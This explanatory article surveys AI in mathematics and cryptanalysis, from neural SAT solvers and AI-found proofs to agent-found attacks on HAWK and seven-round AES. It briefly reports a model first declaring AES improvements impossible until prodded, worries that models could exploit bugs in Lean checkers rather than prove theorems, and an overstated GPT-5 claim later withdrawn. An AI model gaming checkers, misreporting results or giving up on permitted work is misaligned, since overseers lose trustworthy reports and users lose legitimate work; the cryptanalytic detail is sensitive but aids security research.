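Suppose a solver starts on the toy cipher by guessing b = 1. The clause (a or not b) forces a = 1, which violates (not a or not b), so b must be 0. If the solver then guesses a = 0, (a or b or c) forces c = 1, which violates (a or not c). So a must be 1, and c = 1 follows. A solver that started with a = 1 would get c = 1 and b = 0 immediately, with no contradictions. Both routes lead to the same key, so a network can choose the guesses without risking a wrong answer.

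*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) describes NeuroSAT, an early attempt to do without a conventional solver. The network learned to predict whether a problem has a solution and could then often find solutions to small graph problems, but it was not competitive with good conventional solvers. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later neural solver that, unusually, was also tested on a cryptographic problem, finding inputs to the hash function SHA-1.

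*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) used a version of NeuroSAT to advise a conventional solver on which unknowns to guess. Running the network on a large problem can take a second or more, enough time for the solver to make tens of thousands of assignments, so the researchers ran it only occasionally. With this help, the solver MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT Competition within the usual 5,000 seconds, so the network helped on these general problems even after counting the time it took to run.

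### Language models that rewrite the solver

A language model can improve a solver's code in advance, so it adds no running time when the solver is used. Early models could not write a competitive solver from scratch. An experiment in *AutoSAT* (2024) found that they produced programs of under 1,000 tokens, while even a simple modern solver takes more than 5,000. Changing an existing solver worked better. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) reports an 11% improvement for the widely used solver Z3, on a score that combines running time with a penalty for unsolved problems.

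The strongest result comes from SATLUTION, a system that Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. It began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of about 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes, another edited the code, and a cluster of 800 processor nodes tested the result on the 2024 problems. The system also checked the solvers' answers and proofs, and rejected four versions that failed and 11 that crashed on some problems.

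Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which had played no part in their development. The best one solved 347, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up on the same machines. This is good evidence that program search can improve a solver of a kind people had been tuning for decades. However, the totals combine many kinds of problem, so they don't show how much faster the new solvers would be on ciphers.

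### Why ciphers are harder

Many industrial problems consist of loosely connected parts, and a solver can learn to concentrate on the few unknowns that matter far more than the rest. Cipher designers, however, mix every bit with every other, so a wrong guess for one key bit may cause no contradiction until the solver has fixed most of the others. Ciphers also contain many XORs, and knowing only some of an XOR's inputs gives no information about its result. The same property makes parity hard for neural networks to learn.

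All problems from the same cipher share the same equations, apart from the known message and ciphertext bits. A network trained on many of these problems could learn a good order for guessing the unknowns. But ordinary tuning can also find a fixed order, which the solver can then follow without running a network.

Much simpler learning has helped on cryptographic problems. *Adaptive Restart and CEGAR-based Solver for Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions* (2016) presents MapleCrypt, which looks for inputs to a hash function that give a chosen output. As it runs, it learns which of several policies to use for restarting the search, using a multi-armed bandit, which takes almost no computation. It also replaces some steps of the hash function with simpler ones and restores them if the solution is wrong. Together, these techniques make it about twice as fast as most leading solvers, a gain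 of one bit.

People have gained more by building knowledge of a particular attack into the solver or the equations. *CDCL(Crypto) SAT Solvers for Cryptanalysis* (2020) adds specialised reasoning about the cryptographic algorithm to the solver's routines. In 2024 Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang used SAT-based tools to find a collision for SHA-256 reduced to 39 of its 64 steps, with the attacker also choosing the starting state. The solver helped them search for suitable differential trails, and they did not need a neural network.

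Gröbner attacks have had some of their best results against arithmetic-friendly hash functions such as Griffin and Anemoi. Designers build these from a few simple operations on large numbers so that they work efficiently in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The resulting equations have an unusually regular structure. In 2024 Augustin Bariant and colleagues found an ordering of the terms under which the equations already form a Gröbner basis, so an attacker can skip computing one. This cast doubt on the security of some full-round versions. Using the ordering and a way to bypass three rounds, they solved a standard test problem on seven of Griffin's ten rounds in under four hours on one processor core.

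## How did AI get from olympiad proofs to research-level number theory?

In July 2024, an AI system from Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Both systems produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but they work quite differently.

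### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

A theorem in Lean is a line of code, and its proof is more code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The table shows a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that a = x + x for some whole number x.

| Step | Left to prove |
|---|---|
| State the theorem | a + b is even, if a and b are even |
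| Write a as x + x | (x + x) + b is even, if b is even |
| Write b as y + y | (x + x) + (y + y) is even |
| Offer x + y as half the sum | (x + x) + (y + y) = (x + y) + (x + y) |
| Call a routine for simple arithmetic | Nothing |

Steps like these are called tactics. Offering x instead of x + y would leave a false equation, and the arithmetic routine would fail.

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game, as AlphaTensor did with matrix multiplication, and both use a neural network and a tree search to choose moves. In AlphaProof, the position is what is left to prove, each move is a tactic, and the game ends when nothing is left. Only a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win, and shorter proofs score higher. The network trains on the proofs it finds and can then prove harder statements.

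People had written far too few problems in Lean for this training. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, many in several versions, which gave some 80 million statements. Wrong translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. For hard contest problems, it also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

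At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the slowest solution took three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature published the method in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

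### Proofs in ordinary prose

In 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems and reached the gold-medal score of 35. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit.

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers have it attempt each training problem many times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make the reasoning in the successful ones more likely. Users can give it more time, run many attempts in parallel, or have other copies look for mistakes. Because the model reasons in prose, it can draw on any published mathematics, including the large part that nobody has put into Lean. But Lean's kernel cannot check prose, so an error in a plausible argument can go unnoticed.

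Translating a finished proof into Lean used to take years of human work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each proved one small piece. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, mostly on its own (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*). A model can now look for an argument in prose and translate it into Lean afterwards.

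### Erdős problems and the Jacobian conjecture

Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions to problems that Bloom had marked as open because he did not know they had been solved. The researchers withdrew the claim.

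Google researchers then used Gemini to solve several open Erdős problems in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic. Such lists of successes don't show how often a model fails. The Erdős run in FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics tests from Epoch AI, is a better measure. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of its 68 problems on a fixed budget.

OpenAI's best-known result on an Erdős problem concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this in 2026 with arrangements whose number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. It built them from number fields, which mathematicians had not expected to help so much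 with a question about points in the plane. The result has a formal proof of 1.2 million lines.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was another false guess that had stood for decades. The conjecture was that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant measures how much the map stretches small areas or volumes near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse is the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v).

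Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample. To confirm a counterexample, a computer algebra program expands the determinant to check that it is constant, then evaluates the map at two different points to check that the outputs match. The check doesn't require knowing how the model found the formulas. Of the pure mathematics results here, this one is most like a factorisation, which is also hard to find and easy to check.

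### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, which is one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof's example, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

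International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, and that OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. By its account, the larger group exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text in that time, and another model took 17 hours to write a Lean version.

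People supplied the problem and some evidence that it could be solved. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used Claude to build on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

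The written proof is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe it is technically correct but can learn little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who has worked with AlphaEvolve, thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

The Lean version was less reassuring than it looked. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an October preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof. A model translating its own argument can repair or replace steps, so the theorem may be true and the Lean proof sound even if the written proof contains a mistake. On 20 November, AFP reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that mathematicians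 thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. On his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 major results in the release, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs, and almost nobody had understood any of them. Aaronson's wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on unique games for many years, found the paper unreadable without AI help. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the results came from a single prompt. By mid-November nobody had run the full set of Lean checks on many of the results.

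### The Riemann hypothesis

For real numbers s above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, where it equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other points lie on the "critical line", where the real part of s is 1/2.

One way to approach the hypothesis is to prove that a certain share of the zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson proved this for one third of them in 1974, and Brian Conrey for two fifths in 1989. By 2026 the figure had risen to 41.6%. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions could still make up 0% of the zeros.

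Alpöge began serious work on the full problem on 6 October. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese account of his statement, reports that he and Claude first tried existing methods and around 20 October were exploring other routes, including the distribution of primes. It reports that a combination of several methods gave them the breakthrough on 15 November, and that by the next day they had a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

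Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude suggested important ideas for combining the methods. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that the proof uses mathematics he has not mastered. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could know all of that well enough to combine it. The major factoring algorithms also combined known tools, though each used far fewer.

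Alpöge released no paper, only 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about such a proof eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, answers all of them:

- **Is the formal statement right?** Alpöge used the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It comes from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described before the proof existed.
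- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rely on no other unproven assumptions. One checker, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes.

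Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. Just before the Riemann proof appeared, he had finished his own checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept an invalid argument.

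On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of the posting, several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

### VP ≠ VNP

Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture is about two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. If the entries are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the determinant is −2 and the permanent is 10. For a 13×13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly because so many terms cancel. The permanent has no minus signs, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for computing it.

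Valiant conjectured that the size of any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n×n matrix must grow faster than every polynomial in n. Complexity theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. In 2021, Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a similar bound for circuits with only a fixed number of layers.

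On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the full conjecture, about six hours apart. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit sizes as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω hides a constant factor. The best known circuits have size about 2^n. Both proofs first use an elaborate form of compression and then diagonalization, a technique from the nineteenth century. Diagonalization can, for example, produce a string of 0s and 1s that is missing from a list by making it differ from the first string in the first place, from the second string in the second place, and so on.

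Anthropic lists an internal research version of Claude as the only author of its 70-page paper. The Lean version is about 73,000 lines long. According to its documentation, which NDTV quotes, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." By the time Root.cz published *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independent checkers had accepted the Lean code, but Root.cz found no published review by experts.

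### Who has checked what

In early December, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) described the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs as unverified, which was already out of date for the Riemann hypothesis. The table gives the latest known status of each result.

| Result | Form of the evidence | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
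| Jacobian conjecture | Explicit counterexample | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
| Unit distance conjecture | Construction with a proof | Formal proof exists |
| Navier–Stokes | Long prose proof with a different Lean proof | Appears correct, not fully vetted (20 November) |
| October manuscripts | Prose, some with Lean | Many not fully checked (12 November) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean only | Lean and Mathlib communities certify it (21 November) |
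| VP ≠ VNP | Prose and Lean | Outside programs accept Anthropic's Lean proof, no published expert review (late November) |

The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis covers the classical statement. Sutherland's checks also cover the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that conjectures about broader families of functions remain open. It also mentions that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a guide to the proof.

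The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. The rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said they date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2 December 2026).

### Why the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help with factoring

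The hypothesis describes how many primes there are in a given range. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for this range is at most about 550, and similar limits hold for all larger ranges. The primes would then be spread out about as evenly as anyone could hope.

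To factor a 2,048-bit RSA key, an attacker needs one particular number among roughly 2^1013 1,024-bit primes. A more exact count of these primes gives no hint about which of them divides the key.

An attacker also never had to wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a factoring program had relied on the hypothesis being true, people could have written and run the program decades ago, then checked the factors by multiplying them. Number theorists have long assumed the hypothesis in their work, and computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros.

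The proof does strengthen a guarantee in primality testing. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that checks a number using a series of other numbers, called bases. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² always gives the right answer, but for a 2,048-bit number that means about four million bases. Programs instead try a few random bases, because with 64 of them the probability of accepting a composite number as prime is at most 2^−128. The proof makes Miller's guarantee unconditional, but the random test is still faster, and a different method has had an unconditional guarantee since 2002.

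The proof doesn't establish the estimated running time of the number field sieve either, because that estimate relies on a smoothness assumption that the Riemann hypothesis doesn't imply. Google's claimed proof about factoring time needed a separate argument.

New methods inside the 17 million lines could still be useful elsewhere. Hector Pasten, a number theorist quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, hopes that a properly understood proof would work like a Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics. The number field sieve came from applying number theory of this kind to factoring, so the new methods might apply to factoring too, but nobody has reported that they do.

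### What VP ≠ VNP says about ciphers

This proof is about the hardness of the permanent, which no common cipher depends on, so it doesn't show that any common cipher is secure. Factoring could be easy even if VP ≠ VNP. It could also be easy if P ≠ NP, because factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP.

The theorem also covers only the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every fast method fails on some inputs, even rare ones. But a cipher is useful only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

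The bound is weak for matrices of practical size. If the hidden constant in Anthropic's result is 1, the bound exceeds n³ only for matrices with more than 500 billion rows. A proof that AES-128 is secure would have to rule out every attack that takes much less than 2^128 operations, and no known technique comes close to doing this for any real cipher.

Such proofs have a deeper connection to cryptography. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied proofs that use a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a program can test quickly. A good cipher's output should look random even though it is easy to compute. A quick test for the property would distinguish that output from truly random data and so break the cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, these "natural" proofs cannot establish that P ≠ NP. Aaronson expects diagonalization to avoid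 the problem because it can single out one hard function without supplying a test that most functions pass. The VP ≠ VNP proofs therefore don't seem to contain a hidden attack on ciphers.

### Proving a statement and inventing an algorithm

The Riemann hypothesis was already precisely stated, and most mathematicians believed it, so Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they were trying to prove. A model looking for a new attack on RSA has no such statement. Someone could ask it to prove that a program exists which factors any n-bit number in at most n^10 steps, but that claim may be false, and nobody knows how to prove or disprove it.

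Even a proof that such a program exists might be useless in practice. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to turn such a proof into an algorithm. The algorithm runs all possible programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and tests each output by multiplication. It finds the factors in roughly the time the best program would take, multiplied by a constant. That constant is roughly 2 to the length of the best program in bits, or 2^8000 for a program of 1,000 bytes.

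AI models have nevertheless invented algorithms, as well as proving theorems about them. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. It runs in time proportional to the size of the input without making random choices, which researchers had sought for decades. They credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and say that they checked and simplified them. On 24 November OpenAI claimed a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which computers use to split signals into frequencies. Its running time would grow as about n√(log n) instead of n log n. For a million data points, that would make it at most about 4.5 times faster, if the constants are the same.

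Aaronson also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n unknowns in 2^(δn) steps. 3-SAT is a version of the logic problems that SAT solvers handle, in which every clause has three terms. The refutation means that such algorithms exist for every δ above zero, however small. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after this result, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

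This looks more threatening than either of the famous proofs because a SAT solver can attack a cipher. But Courtois and Pieprzyk's equations for AES-128 have 1,600 unknowns, and at that size an algorithm would need a δ below 0.08 to beat trying every key. Rewriting the equations as three-term clauses would add unknowns and require an even smaller δ. The best proven methods before 2026 had a δ of about 0.39. Even an algorithm with a small enough δ could have constants that make it useless at this size.

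These advances make it harder to argue that AI can prove theorems but can't find algorithms. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) thinks it would take "astonishing" luck for every current cryptographic protocol to survive AI mathematicians unharmed, though he had no specific information about a practical break. But the network problem gave the model a much clearer target than factoring does. Any method has to read its whole input, so researchers knew the best possible running time, and the old algorithm was already extremely close to it. Nobody has a useful lower limit on the time factoring takes, so it is unclear whether the number field sieve is nearly the best possible method or very far from it.

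## What have language-model agents found when told to attack ciphers and signature schemes?

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found. One greatly weakens the signature scheme HAWK, and the other speeds up an attack on seven-round AES. Claude worked on both as an agent, meaning a program ran the model in a loop and let it search the literature, write and run code, and choose what to try next. Other groups have since used agents to break weakened hash functions and small keys of a code-based scheme.

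### The puzzle behind a HAWK key

In May 2026 NIST chose HAWK for the third round of its competition for additional post-quantum signature schemes. HAWK was fast, needed only whole-number arithmetic and had signatures of just 555 bytes.

HAWK's security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem. Two lattices are isomorphic if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other, and the problem is to find that rotation or reflection. HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and disguises it. In a two-dimensional version, the owner secretly picks two arrows that generate the grid, such as (2, 1) and (5, 3), and publishes only their lengths and the angle between them. The squared lengths, 5 and 34, and the dot product, 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13, give this information.

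An attacker knows that the grid contains arrows of length 1 and looks for them. Adding x copies of the first arrow to y copies of the second gives an arrow with squared length 5x² + 26xy + 34y². This equals 1 for x = 3, y = −1 and for x = −5, y = 2. These two short arrows are perpendicular, so the attacker can use them as axes and work out a key that works as well as the original for signing. The search is easy in two dimensions, but the lattice in HAWK-512 has 1,024 dimensions.

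### A symmetry that halves the search

An automorphism is a rotation or reflection that moves a lattice onto itself. One automorphism of the ordinary grid swaps the two coordinates of every point. In terms of the published arrows, it looks much less simple:

- the first arrow goes to −7 times the first plus 3 times the second
- the second arrow goes to −16 times the first plus 7 times the second

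Suppose the attacker somehow learns these four numbers. A little algebra then shows that the swap leaves the combination (−2, 1) in place and reverses the combination (−8, 3). All the points that stay in place are multiples of the first, and all the points that are reversed are multiples of the second. Half the sum of the two is (−5, 2) and half their difference is (3, −1), which are the short arrows from before. Knowing the automorphism therefore lets the attacker replace one two-dimensional search with two one-dimensional searches.

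Some automorphisms of HAWK's lattice, such as negating every vector, are obvious from the public key but don't help an attacker. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that almost any other automorphism would let an attacker work in half as many dimensions, but they did not show how to find one.

A real HAWK key is a 2×2 matrix B whose entries are polynomials with n whole-number coefficients, where n is 256, 512 or 1,024. Claude's attack replaces x with −x in every entry, so that 3 + 5x + 2x², for example, becomes 3 − 5x + 2x². This gives a second matrix B′, and the matrix V = B⁻¹B′ relates the two. The attacker knows neither B nor B′, but V must satisfy linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice with only n dimensions, instead of the 2n of HAWK's lattice. V is one of the n + 2 shortest vectors in this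 smaller lattice, and the attacker can identify it, up to sign, by checking which entries are odd and which are even. V then gives an automorphism that van Gent and Pulles's method turns into a working key.

Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the whole attack only needs to find shortest vectors in lattices of at most n/2 + 1 dimensions. The dimension falls from n to about n/2 because the attack's lattices closely resemble the ordinary grid. Léo Ducas had already shown how to reduce a search in a disguised grid of d dimensions to searches in about d/2 dimensions. On HAWK's original lattice, his method needs searches in n + 1 dimensions, which is no better than the attack the designers had allowed for.

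| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of each search, before | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| Dimensions of each search, after | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Operations for one search, before | 2^62 | 2^132 | 2^274 |
| Operations for one search, after | 2^38 | 2^75 | 2^150 |
| Logic gates for the whole attack, before | | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Logic gates for the whole attack, after (proven method) | | 2^108 | 2^182 |
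| Logic gates for the whole attack, after (heuristic estimate) | | 2^81 | 2^147 |

Anthropic puts the work needed to break HAWK-256 before the new attack at 2^64, rather than 2^62. It says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, which is consistent with the figures for single searches and the heuristic estimates. The proven method removes only 42 of HAWK-512's 150 bits, partly because it allows for almost 4 million searches. All the gate counts leave out memory access, which would add a lot of work.

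Straznickas and Weis's program recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and HAWK's reference software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. They have not tried the attack on HAWK-512. It does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. They tried to halve the dimension again and failed.

### From discovery to withdrawal

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's API prices. The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

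Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it and pointed out where parts of it needed proper credit. Straznickas and Weis say credit is harder to get right when an AI has done the work. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a newsletter from the vendor Qtonic Quantum, reports that a cryptographer replied within about five hours of the public announcement on NIST's mailing list that the result checked out independently. The designers, who had known about the attack for weeks, withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Saarinen dates the withdrawal to 29 July.

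### One less guess for seven-round AES

The AES result improves a meet-in-the-middle attack. In a simple example of this technique, someone encrypts a message twice, with two separate 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2^40 attempts. An attacker who has the message and the ciphertext can instead encrypt the message under each of the roughly one million possible first keys and store the results in a table. The attacker then decrypts the ciphertext under each possible second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes about 2^21 steps and enough memory to store the table.

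Against AES, the table covers the four middle rounds. The attacker takes 256 messages that differ in only one byte as they enter these rounds, and records one byte of each result. There are 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes, but in 2008 Demirci and Selçuk showed that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. Later researchers found ways to store far fewer in the table. The attacker guesses parts of the key used in the outer rounds, undoes those rounds, and checks whether the resulting list is in the table. If it is, the guess is probably right.

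The best earlier attack of this kind that uses 2^105 chosen messages dates from 2013. It tests about 2^72 pairs of messages and tries 2^24 key guesses for each pair. It has to try all 256 values of one of the guessed bytes, and Claude found a way to avoid guessing that byte.

A trick from 2010 had already removed a different byte. That byte only changes the order of the list, so an attacker can ignore it by recording how often each value occurs. The remaining byte was harder to remove because it changes the values through the AES S-box. But the algebraic structure of the S-box, described earlier, lets the attacker rearrange the equations until the only unknowns are one number that multiplies every entry and another that is added to every entry.

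Such a change doesn't affect ratios of differences. For example, multiplying the ordinary numbers 2, 3 and 7 by 5 and adding 4 gives 14, 19 and 39. The ratio (7 − 2) / (3 − 2) is 5, and so is (39 − 14) / (19 − 14). Claude's "Möbius Bridge" uses ratios of this kind to make a fingerprint of each list. The fingerprint combines the differences between all pairs of entries, so the order of the list doesn't matter either. The attacker stores the fingerprints in the table and no longer needs to guess the byte.

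The first version of the fingerprint took so long to calculate that it cancelled the saving. Claude then found shortcuts that cut the work for each table entry from about 520,000 lookups to about 390. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini put the attack at between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how they count, compared with 2^99 in 2013. Anthropic announced this as a 200- to 800-fold gain.

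The new attack still requires the victim to make 2^105 encryptions, 64 times as many as in the whole 2013 computation. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2016 attack that takes 2^99 time but needs only 2^97 messages, though it uses more memory. If each chosen message counts as one operation, the 2016 attack still takes fewer operations overall than the new one. Nasr and Carlini therefore claim a record only for attacks that use 2^105 messages.

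### Getting Claude to try, and checking what it found

In the AES run, Claude at first claimed that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and it wrote in an early message that AES with five or six rounds "is just genuinely hard". A researcher replied that the models needed a lot of prompting because they assumed the problem was impossible. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to require new ideas. In one such assignment, included in the reasoning record that Anthropic (2026) released, Claude gave the model the role of "inventor" and asked for a new family of attacks on six-round AES.

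After some progress on six rounds, the researcher suggested seven. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, telling Claude to stop looking for easy attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. Claude had the main idea at the end of those three days and refined it over the next few. By then it had written about a billion tokens, and the run had cost roughly $100,000.

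Because the attack is too large to run, Nasr and Carlini checked its parts. They proved that the right key gives a matching fingerprint, except in rare cases that the attack allows for. A formal proof in Lean shows that wrong keys rarely match. They also ran the complete attack on a tiny relative of AES with a 24-bit key. The attack is useful only as a test there, because building the table takes far longer than trying every key. For both the old attack and the new one, they timed the two calculations that make up most of the computation.

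These checks are good evidence that the pieces work together and that the speedup isn't just a counting error. But the total still comes from multiplying small measurements by enormous numbers. The checking and writing took several hundred hours, and Nasr and Carlini say it "feels uncomfortable" to mainly verify a model's output.

### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also announced preliminary results on the ciphers LEA, which is an international standard for devices with little computing power, and Serpent, which competed with AES in the 1990s.

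| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^99 time, 2^105 messages | 2^89 to 2^91 time, 2^105 messages |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 time, 2^98 message pairs | Under an hour on a desktop computer, fewer than 2^30 messages |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | 2^90 time, over 2^70 message pairs | Practical, but Anthropic gave no figures |

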